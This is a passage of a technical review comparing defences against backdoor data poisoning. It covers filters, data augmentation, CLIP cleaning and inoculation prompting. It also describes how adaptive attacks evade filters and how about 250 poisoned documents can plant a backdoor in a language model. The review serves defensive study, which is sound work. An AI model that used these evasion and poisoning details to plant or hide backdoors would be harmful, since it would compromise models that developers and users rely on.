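The last row of the table describes attacks designed to defeat filters, such as Adap-Blend, in which some triggered images keep their correct labels. Because the trigger alone no longer determines the label, the network learns to use it together with the rest of the picture, so its representations of poisoned images become more like those of clean ones.

Three attacks use this idea. In TaCT, the trigger works only on images from one source class. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch work on images from any class and use weaker, more varied triggers in the training data than at test time, so that the poisoned images don't form a tight cluster and the attack still succeeds.

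Qi and colleagues' benchmark tested all three attacks using ResNet-18. The table gives the percentage of poisoned samples that each filter caught.

| Filter | TaCT, CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | TaCT, GTSRB | Adap-Patch, GTSRB | Adap-Blend, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 25.3 | 1.1 | 51.6 | 98.7 | 64.7 | 43.4 |
| Activation Clustering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
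| SCAn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 100 | 77.8 | 90.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confusion Training | 100 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 98.5 | 94.2 | 98.3 |

SPECTRE did well on CIFAR-10, where no attack succeeded more than 3.9% of the time after filtering. On the traffic signs it caught no poisoned images in any run, and the attacks succeeded about as often as they did without a defence. Spectral Signatures caught more poisoned images on the traffic signs, but it also deleted 18% to 25% of the clean ones.

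The zeros probably occurred because SPECTRE deletes images only from the classes it rates most suspicious, and the target class was not among them. Even deleting images at random from the target class would have removed some of the poison.

We also can't conclude from the zeros that the adaptive designs caused the failure. In the separate study of latent separability, Qi and colleagues ran SPECTRE on the traffic signs against the ordinary Blend attack at a poison rate of 0.3%, and it caught none of the poisoned samples either. It caught 98.7% in the benchmark, where the poison rate was about 1%. SPECTRE may therefore not help an owner whose dataset has many classes and little poison, even if the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

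SPECTRE's success on CIFAR-10 also depended on the setup. The separability study used ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters, compared with 11.2 million for ResNet-18. With ResNet-20, SPECTRE caught at least 96.4% of the poison in each of six non-adaptive attacks, but only 6.9% of the Adap-Blend samples and none of the Adap-Patch samples. Those two attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time after filtering. ResNet-18 separates Adap-Blend samples from clean ones much more clearly, which explains at least part of the difference. The study also let SPECTRE delete samples from only one class, while the benchmark allowed five, so a wrong guess about the target class did more harm.

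A larger network does not reliably help. SPECTRE detected none of the adaptive poison on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 or MobileNetV2, although both produce much larger representations than ResNet-20.

An attacker gives up some success to evade a filter. With 150 poisoned samples and no correctly labelled triggered images, Adap-Blend succeeded 89.0% of the time without a defence, and SPECTRE detected 67.3% of the poison. Adding 150 such images lowered attack success to 76.5% and SPECTRE's detection rate to 6.9%. With 450, SPECTRE detected none of the poison, but the attack succeeded only 56.5% of the time. The attacker also has to use few poisoned samples, because the attacks became much easier to detect as the number approached 1,000.

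These attacks also defeat Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates the samples that the network learns fastest. A trigger that sometimes appears with labels other than the target label is harder to learn, so the network no longer learns the poisoned samples unusually fast. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the three attacks succeeded 95.1% to 99.9% of the time after this defence.

Confusion Training held up best, with attack success of at most 2.2% after retraining in all six tests. It relies on a network still being able to learn the trigger after losing the ability to recognise ordinary objects. Qi and colleagues tested this with two further attacks, each poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10. In the first, images with the trigger were relabelled as the class after their own, so the network had to recognise the object to fit the poisoned label. Confusion Training caught 86.6% of the poison, and the attack succeeded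 5.7% of the time after retraining. The second used rotation as the trigger, which adds no unusual pattern to the image. Confusion Training caught 83.6% of the poison, and attack success was 7.2%.

The filter's designers chose both tests, and neither attack was built to defeat the filter. They acknowledge that Confusion Training has no guarantee and that stronger adaptive attacks may exist.

### Attackers who adapt to augmentation

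The evidence on augmentation comes from Borgnia and colleagues, who used Witches' Brew, a different kind of attack that has no trigger. The attacker makes small changes to training images, and an adaptive attacker accounts for the augmentation when calculating them. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Augmentation | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way mixup | 45 | 73 |
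| Cutout | 60 | 81 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 |
| Four-way mixup | 5 | 55 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5 | 20 |

The clearest result is that four-way mixup stopped nearly every attack until the attacker knew about it. Each figure comes from about 20 trials, so the other changes are less certain. Successful attacks against MaxUp rose from roughly one to four, which could easily be chance. The drop for CutMix is probably chance too, since knowing about a defence should not make an attack worse. MaxUp had the lowest attack success rate against the adaptive attacker, but it reduced clean accuracy.

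This attack has to work on only one image, whereas a backdoor has to work on any image with the trigger, so these percentages do not estimate how often a backdoor would survive. The attackers also adapt differently. Someone who pastes an ordinary patch has no calculation to repeat and would more likely switch to another trigger, such as a pattern over the whole image.

The results are more relevant to backdoors that rely on calculated changes, such as the one in *Sleeper Agent*. That attack aligns gradients in much the same way as Witches' Brew, and mixup weakened it only a little. Borgnia and colleagues' backdoor tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the augmentation, and the search found no test of CutMix against a backdoor attacker who did.

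### Using augmentation to help a filter

Ordinary crops and flips can also make poison easier to find. Qi and colleagues cite evidence for this from the separability study. One possible reason is that crops and flips make individual poisoned images harder to memorise, so the network has to learn the trigger as a general rule, which leaves a stronger trace in its representations.

The effect of augmentation on filters varies too much to rely on. In the separability study, Qi and colleagues note that augmentation can change a filter's results significantly and that a defender cannot know in advance whether to use it. They ran each filter on networks trained with and without augmentation and reported the better result, so their detection rates are optimistic. This makes SPECTRE's failures in that study more convincing.

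Strong augmentation such as CutMix might weaken filters such as Spectral Signatures, because it is meant to stop the network from relying on the trigger, and the filters need that reliance. An owner who wants to use both should probably filter first, using a network trained with crops and flips at most, and then train the final network with CutMix. This order follows from how the methods work, but no direct test of it turned up.

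### Poison in generated images

Generated training images can introduce a backdoor that was not in the original data. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* studies dataset owners who enlarge a small dataset with images from a diffusion model. The attacker tampers with how some target-class images are generated, but their labels stay correct.

The paper attributes the weakness of earlier clean-label attacks on generated images to a clean network's confidence in the correct class after the attacker has added the trigger. If the network can still recognise the object easily, it has little need to learn the trigger. On a small subset of ImageNet, this confidence was 0.33 for natural images and 0.45 for generated ones. On a dataset of pets, however, it was 0.29 and 0.30, a difference that seems too small to explain a large drop in attack success.

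The new attack changes the diffusion model's internal representation of the image instead of the finished picture. According to the paper, this raises attack success by an average of 46.43% with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and the attack withstands current defences.

The new attack does not undermine every defence that uses generated images. It requires access to the generation process or its output, and in Struppek and colleagues' method the owner controls how the images are generated. An owner who downloads generated images, or uses a generator from an unknown source, should treat the images as suspect and filter them too.

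### When filtering and robust training are nearly the same problem

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) ask whether a model can resist a backdoor without the defender finding the poison. They show that, under certain assumptions, removing the poison and learning a model that resists the trigger are nearly equivalent problems.

They call the spare capacity that makes a backdoor possible a problem's memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate, irrelevant sets of inputs that a classifier can label in any way while still labelling ordinary data correctly. For backdoors, these sets consist of inputs with a trigger.

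Suppose each input consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Ordinary inputs have $x$ between −1 and 1 and $y = 0$, and their true class is the sign of $x$. The trigger sets $y$ to 10. The classifier

$$h(x,y) = \operatorname{sign}(x+y)$$

labels every ordinary input correctly and every triggered input positive. A classifier that can use only $x$ cannot contain this backdoor. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the general result: a nonzero memorisation capacity for triggered inputs means that a successful attack exists, and a capacity of zero rules one out within this framework.

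If the owner augments the data in this example by adding large random values to $y$ during training, $y$ no longer predicts the label and the classifier has to rely on $x$. But augmentation protects only against triggers that its changes disrupt, so this does nothing against a trigger that uses a third number, $z$.

Filtering and robust training are nearly equivalent, which is easiest to see in a dirty-label attack. If the owner removes the poisoned samples, they can train a model on clean data. Conversely, if they have a model that classifies triggered inputs correctly, its predictions will differ from the false labels on the poisoned samples, which shows the owner which samples to remove.

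Manoj and Blum's version depends on strong assumptions. There are only two classes, and some available classifier labels all ordinary data correctly. The attacker gives every poisoned sample the wrong label. The defender can draw clean examples and knows the family of possible triggers, though not which one the attacker chose.

A model that resists a backdoor well may still be a poor filter when poison is rare, because it also misclassifies clean images. Suppose a defended model has a clean accuracy of 94% and an attack success rate of 2%, and that the same rates hold on the training images. In a dataset of 50,000 images with 150 poisoned, flagging every image whose label differs from the model's prediction would catch about 147 poisoned images and 2,991 clean ones. Fewer than 5% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

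The argument also fails for clean-label attacks, because a model that correctly recognises a patched image of a truck predicts the label it was given, "truck". CutMix can therefore weaken the backdoor without giving the owner any way to find the poison. The theory does not show that CutMix relies on hidden filtering to defeat clean-label patches, where it has its best results.

Manoj and Blum also connect augmentation with detection through adversarial training, which trains the model on the worst permitted alteration of each input. If the permitted alterations include the trigger, the model will see ordinary stop signs with the sticker labelled "stop", while the poisoned samples label the same kind of image "speed limit". If no classifier can fit both, the remaining error reveals the attack. Manoj and Blum show that, under certain assumptions, adversarial training detects a large enough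 amount of poison, and that if it detects nothing, the resulting model resists the backdoor. Random crops and CutMix offer no such guarantee, because they do not search for the worst alteration or cover a known family of triggers.

### Why every defence needs an assumption

A defender usually does not know the family of possible triggers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues, mainly from examples, that without some assumption about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

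In one experiment, computer-generated hats were pasted onto some of the cats in ImageNet, and the labels were left correct. A network trained on these images became more likely to classify other pictures as cats when they contained a hat. The training images were fairly plausible, since a dataset could contain cats in hats without any attack. In another example, adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ImageNet classifier more likely to answer "tennis ball", even though nobody had altered the training data.

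Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions and describe how each can fail. Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SPECTRE assume that poisoned and clean representations separate, but the adaptive attacks above suppress that separation. Other defences assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which may not be true of a trigger such as a hat. A third group assumes that poisoned samples do not help the model classify clean data, but clean-label poisoned samples can help. Defences with formal guarantees assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, although real datasets also contain important features that appear in only a few images.

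Augmentation is best grouped with the defences that assume something about the trigger's shape. CutMix weakens the network's reliance on a small, isolated feature, whether an attacker added it or it occurs naturally. Confusion Training uses extra information from its trusted images. If none of the cats in those images wear hats, the method may expose the hat as a separate rule, but it could do the same to a harmless feature that the trusted images lack.

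Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much one more example with a feature changes the model. For a feature φ, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average performance on unseen examples with that feature when the training set contains exactly $k$ others. The strength is then

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

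One more picture of a rare dog breed may considerably improve a network's performance on that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes little. In this sense, the breed is a stronger feature than grass. A backdoor trigger should also be strong, because the network can learn to respond to it from a few examples. To illustrate this measure of strength, the researchers put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical filter uses an approximation that takes less computation, then removes the examples that contain the strongest feature.

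The argument for this assumption is that if the trigger were not the strongest feature, another feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the attacker's. But even a clean dataset has a strongest feature, so without a further check, the filter could remove a rare breed of dog from clean data.

Whether a hat should count as evidence for "cat" depends on what the owner wants the model to do, so no one can decide it from the data alone. A reviewer of the flagged images can decide that hats should not matter without knowing whether an attacker added them. They could then delete the cats in hats, or keep them and add hats to pictures of every class.

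## Larger datasets and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Larger training sets may have a thousand classes or none, poisoned points can make up a far smaller share of the data, and a training run may be too expensive to repeat. Each of these differences affects both filtering and augmentation.

### A review of defences on three image datasets

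Over 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Abad and colleagues therefore ran over 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four networks, five attacks and poison rates of up to 20%. They ran every defence with the default settings in its published code.

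The table gives their CIFAR-100 results for two filters, averaged over attacks and networks. The second column is a calculation from class sizes that assumes a dirty-label attack giving all the poisoned images the same target label.

| Poison rate | Poisoned share of the target class | Spectral Signatures: attack success | Spectral Signatures: clean accuracy | Meta-Sift: attack success | Meta-Sift: clean accuracy |
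|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 69.1% | – | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 12.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 63.5% | 57.9% | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| 5% | 83% | 79.6% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 12.2% |
| 20% | 95% | 95.3% | 46.5% | 68.3% | 9.1% |

Spectral Signatures gave little protection. The attacks succeeded about 74% of the time on average without a defence. With the filter, the average over the four poison rates was 70%, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same runs. When there was no attack, the filter lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points, compared with about three in Qi and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10.

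The second column suggests one reason. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 images, so an attacker who poisons 1% of the dataset can double the size of the target class. Once most of a class is poison, its clean images become the outliers that Spectral Signatures deletes. On ImageNet-1K, even a poison rate of 0.5% would make more than four fifths of the target class poison. Tests on ten-class datasets often use these poison rates, but the same rates amount to a much heavier attack on a dataset with 100 or 1,000 classes.

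Default settings probably explain part of the failure too. Spectral Signatures needs an estimate of the amount of poison, and an estimate fixed in advance cannot suit every poison rate from 0 to 20%. Meta-Sift keeps only a small set of images that are probably clean. A default size that suits ten classes would give each of 100 classes only a tenth as many images, which could explain a clean accuracy of 12.6% without any attack. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are.

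On ImageNet-1K, Meta-Sift was the only defence that combined high clean accuracy with a low attack success rate. Its clean accuracy was about 71% at every poison rate, and its attack success rate never exceeded 1.4%. Abad and colleagues conclude that only Meta-Sift scales to this dataset.

That conclusion may overstate how much the selection step helped. The four undefended networks averaged 69.4% accuracy on unpoisoned data, and a network trained from scratch on a small selected set should do much worse. At a poison rate of 20%, over 99% of the target class would be poison, which leaves Meta-Sift few clean images of that class to select. The results would make more sense if the networks had already learned ImageNet from clean data and then trained only briefly on the selected images. They would then keep their accuracy and have little chance to learn the trigger.

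Other ImageNet-1K figures come from failed training. With neural attention distillation, clean accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, and the attack success rate was between 43% and 50%. An average near 50% may occur simply because about half of the networks assigned every image to the target class.

The review did not test CutMix, mixup or any other defence based on strong augmentation, so its results cannot be used to rank filtering against augmentation. On CIFAR-100, neural attention distillation and PDB gave the best balance of clean accuracy and attack success, both with clean accuracy between 60% and 65% and attack success between 20% and 37%. PDB plants a second backdoor for the defender, much like the method of Liu and colleagues.

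### Filtering image-text pairs

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) learns from images and their captions instead of labelled classes. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each caption. Training moves the two lists closer together if the image and caption match and further apart if they don't. To classify an image, the user compares its list with the lists for captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest.

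An attacker can put a patch on a few images and change their captions to mention a banana. The model then places any image with the patch close to the word "banana". Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering work one class at a time, so it is not obvious how to use them to search captioned images.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter that does not need classes. The experiments used the 2.3 million web images from Conceptual Captions that could still be downloaded. Poisoning 0.01% of the image-caption pairs, or about 230, gave a patch attack a 100% success rate.

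The defender first trains CLIP on the suspect data, then compares each image with a random batch of about 2,000 pairs. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. One of the scores they tested is

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

An image scores about 1 if its region is as crowded as its neighbours' regions. If its distance is 0.8 and its neighbours' distances are all 0.4, it scores 2 and looks suspicious.

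This works because the model places poisoned images close to one another but far from clean ones, and a random batch rarely contains many poisoned images. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image is the only one in its batch of 1,024 pairs about 90% of the time ($0.9999^{1023} \approx 0.90$). Its nearest neighbours are then all clean and far away. Rarity therefore makes poison easier to find with this method but harder to find with Spectral Signatures.

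The method works less well when poisoned images are common enough to be each other's neighbours. With $k = 16$, it ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 99.86% of the time at a poison rate of 0.01%, but only 63% of the time at 10%. Raising $k$ to 256 increased the 63% to 99.99%.

Huang and colleagues then deleted the 10% of pairs that scored highest under a refined version of the formula and retrained CLIP from scratch. They compared this filtering, on the same poisoned data, with RoCLIP, which relies on heavy augmentation, and with SafeCLIP, which separates safe from risky pairs and trains on them differently. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

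| Trigger | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filter | Filter and self-supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, changed captions | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Patch, original captions | 95.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour filter | 78.7 | 14.6 | 54.5 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 83.8 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Faint picture (Blend) | 75.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7 | 13.9 | 30.9 | 15.0 | 0.2 |

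Augmentation stopped the patch attacks almost completely but stopped only half of the Blend attacks, which fits the earlier argument that a trigger covering the whole image is hard to disrupt. RoCLIP also lowered clean accuracy from 16–17% to 12–13%, while the filter alone lowered it by at most one point. These accuracies are all low because CLIP normally trains on far more data.

The last column combines the filter with self-supervised training, because RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both use such training. This raised clean accuracy to about 17.5% and reduced every attack's success rate to 0.3% or less. The result is good evidence for filtering first and then training with a more robust method, though the filter's designers ran the comparison.

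Deleting 10% of the data removes about 230,000 pairs to catch 230 poisoned ones. The loss in accuracy is small partly because many of the deleted pairs are useless, such as captions paired with a picture that reads "this image is no longer available". Removing only 1% was enough for the patch, and 5% for most of the other triggers.

The filter flags many clean pairs in some settings. To catch 95% of the poison with ResNet-50 as the image network, it had to flag 0.25% of the clean pairs in the ordinary patch attack, but 11.2% when the captions were genuine. With a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, those figures rose to 22.9% and 79.1%. The defender can filter with ResNet-50 and then train a different network on the remaining data. Detection takes only 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but the defender must train CLIP on the suspect data beforehand and again after filtering,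 at roughly 100 processor-hours per run.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls the training and tries to lower the poisoned images' scores. Detection instead rose slightly, from 99.86% to 100%. Real attackers have less control, but other strategies could still work. Using genuine captions remains the more obvious option for an attacker, especially since detection of that attack fell from 97.1% to 89.7% on a larger dataset of 12 million pairs.

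The filter also found a repeated caption that nobody appears to have planted. It describes a birthday cake with number-shaped candles and occurs 798 times in the data, always with similar images. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from these images. When they added it to other photographs, their model matched 92.4% of them with the cake caption, and a publicly released model matched 98.9%. When they used the same procedure to target an ordinary class, the great white shark, it succeeded only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time in two attempts. This is a large-scale case of the problem Khaddaj and colleagues describe, in which a natural feature of the data behaves just like a backdoor.

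### Fine-tuning CLIP with augmentation

An owner who cannot afford to train CLIP again may prefer to repair it. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, fine-tune the backdoored model on 100,000 trusted pairs. Alongside the usual training, they make an altered copy of each image and each caption, and train the model to represent the copy much like the original. The combined loss is

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{pairs}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{copies}}$$

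The first term preserves the connection between images and text. The second compares images only with images and captions only with captions, so the model has to represent a picture by its own content.

They also tried the same loss during the original training, on three million pairs of which 1,500 were poisoned. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Training | Patch | Blend | WaNet | Patch, original captions |
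|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 83.6 |
| Augmented copies during training on poisoned data | 90.7 | 99.2 | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning on trusted pairs, no augmented copies | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning on trusted pairs, with augmented copies | 10.5 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 11.1 |

Neither the trusted data nor the augmentation was enough alone. In the first three attacks, every poisoned image has a false caption, so training on the pairs keeps strengthening the link between trigger and target, whatever the model learns from the altered copies. When the captions are genuine, the model can learn from the bananas instead, and augmentation removed the backdoor completely. CutMix had its best results in the same situation. RoCLIP succeeded against patches with false captions, so stronger methods can sometimes do better during training.

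The repair needs a lot of trusted data. With 10,000 trusted pairs instead of 100,000, the patch attack still succeeded 53% of the time. Bansal and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a CLIP model that had been trained on 400 million pairs. Fine-tuning on 250,000 trusted pairs reduced attack success from 94.6% to 17% and clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), however, later found in *Perturb and Recover* that existing methods for cleaning CLIP were ineffective against simple structured triggers, both patch and blended. They propose a different fine-tuning method and report that it removes these backdoors while the model still performs well on ordinary inputs.

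Other researchers first reconstruct the trigger. *Neural Antidote* (2025) then adjusts the text prompts that describe each class, and reports an average clean accuracy of 58.9% and attack success of 0.4% over seven attacks. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) adds the reconstructed trigger to trusted images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them, which reduces attack success below 10%. This augmentation targets one trigger, so it depends on reconstructing that trigger accurately.

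### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Bansal and colleagues found that 75 poisoned pairs among three million were enough for the attack to succeed 95% of the time. When they kept 1,500 poisoned pairs and increased the dataset from 500,000 to three million pairs, the attack succeeded at least about 99% of the time at every size. The number of poisoned pairs seemed to matter more than their share of the data.

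Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

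The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the about 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned examples paired a harmful question and a trigger with a harmful answer, and the number of these examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor only slowly.

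Contrary to the usual intuition about scale, more clean data does not dilute the attack. A larger collection also gives an attacker more places to insert 250 documents.

### What that number demands of a filter

Suppose the 260 billion tokens come in documents of 1,000 tokens each. The corpus then has 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. To leave no more than 100, the filter has to catch at least 150 of the 250, or 60%. That sounds easy, but the attacker can plant more. If the attacker plants $N$ documents, the filter needs a true positive rate of at least

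$$1 - \frac{100}{N}$$

To leave only 100 poisoned documents, a defender would have to remove 90% of them if there were 1,000 and 99% if there were 10,000. Even 10,000 would be only 0.004% of the corpus. The limit of 100 comes from one attack that makes a model produce gibberish, and another attack might need fewer documents.

False positives are a problem mainly if people have to check what the filter flags. A false positive rate of 1% means 2.6 million clean documents, too many to read. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 1.7 million. A developer who deletes flagged documents unread can accept a much higher rate. If the deleted 1% is no more valuable than the rest, losing it should do little harm. Huang and colleagues lost little by deleting 10% of their image-text pairs. The danger is that the 1% contains most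 of the text in a rare language or on an unusual subject.

The kind of filter also matters. For 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, Tran and colleagues' guarantee for Spectral Signatures holds only if the poisoned and clean averages are about 2,500 standard deviations apart. The filter can work with less separation, but the figure shows why a method that looks for the main direction of variation is a poor choice here. A method that looks for isolated points, like the one for CLIP, should be less affected by the poison's rarity, although it would also flag the many unusual but harmless documents in a web corpus.

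Souly and colleagues' first attack may be unusually easy to filter, because hundreds of random tokens do not resemble normal writing. A developer who already removes low-quality text might catch much of it without looking for poisoned data. A document that switches from fluent English to fluent German and a well-written answer to a harmful question both look far more ordinary.

### Paraphrasing and rewriting

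For language models, the developer can augment the training data by replacing, deleting or reordering words at random, or by having a trusted language model paraphrase each document. A good paraphrase will probably remove an odd trigger such as "travelerthehorse", the made-up word from Chen and colleagues' film reviews. It will probably keep a trigger that carries meaning, such as a person's name or a subject, because a faithful paraphrase has to preserve the meaning.

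The constant number of poisoned documents also matters for paraphrasing. If paraphrasing leaves the trigger intact in a share $s$ of the $N$ planted documents, $sN$ working copies remain. To leave at most 100, $s$ has to be 40% or less with 250 planted documents, and 1% or less with 10,000. Paraphrasing therefore has to be about as reliable as filtering, although it doesn't require identifying which documents are poisoned.

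Removing the trigger may also leave the rest of the poison active. Suppose a fine-tuning example contains a harmful question, a trigger and a harmful answer. If the paraphrase drops the trigger but keeps the answer, the model learns to answer harmful questions without any trigger. This fault is at least easier to find in ordinary testing than one that appears only with the trigger. To remove it, the developer would also need a trusted model to write a new answer, much as Struppek and colleagues used a teacher network to correct the false labels on regenerated images.

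The amount of computation is another obstacle. By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes or generates, and six for each token it trains on. Rewriting a whole corpus with a model the same size as the one being trained would add about two thirds to the computation needed for training. It is more practical to rewrite a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples, or only the documents that a filter flags as suspicious.

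### Marking suspected examples instead of deleting them

Deletion works badly when most examples combine good and bad behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which nearly all the training answers were in French, which the developer wanted, but also in capital letters, which the developer did not. Deleting every answer in capitals would leave only 5% of the data.

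Inoculation prompting keeps these examples and adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, such as writing in capitals. The model can then learn to link the capitals to the instruction and the French to the task. The developer leaves the instruction out once the model is in use. The instruction is a trigger that the defender adds deliberately, like Liu and colleagues' black square.

The ordinary version adds the instruction to every example, so the model never sees the good behaviour without it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues instead pick out 5% of the examples that they are confident are clean. They give these examples varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted behaviour, and repeat the examples until they make up 25% of the training run. They add the instruction to all the other examples.

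They tested this on six combinations of model and behaviour, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three of the unwanted behaviours were harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. In every case, when prompts did not request the unwanted behaviour, it appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the desired behaviour. Training on only the 5% of examples that a perfect filter would leave preserved much less of the desired behaviour. Repeating those examples to fill a full-length training run helped, but answer quality fell. A full-sized dataset of clean examples still gave less leakage than the new method.

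Leakage rose substantially when Dymkiewicz and colleagues missorted examples with the unwanted behaviour into the clean set, but it hardly changed when they put clean examples under the instruction.

The method suggests why. An example in the clean set appears five times as often as it would without repetition, and its prompt teaches the model that the behaviour is normal when nobody has asked for it. A missed example therefore does more damage than if the developer had only failed to delete it. A false alarm does less damage than a wrongful deletion, because the example stays in the training set and can still teach the model French. Developers using this method should therefore put an example in the clean set only when they are nearly certain about it.

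The test of false alarms was somewhat generous, however, because the experimenters replaced unwanted answers with clean ones without shrinking the clean set, so the total clean data grew. In practice, each false alarm removes an example from the clean set. Their other results suggest that this loss may be tolerable, since repeating a clean set of only 1% also reduced leakage considerably.

False alarms even had a benefit. Anyone who uses the training instruction can still trigger the unwanted behaviour, but when half of the answers under that instruction were clean, the instruction triggered it only about half as often.

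None of the six cases involved an attacker. The developer knew the unwanted behaviour and could write an instruction to elicit it. With a hidden backdoor, the developer may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and a few hundred poisoned examples could easily end up in the clean set, where repetition would strengthen their effect.
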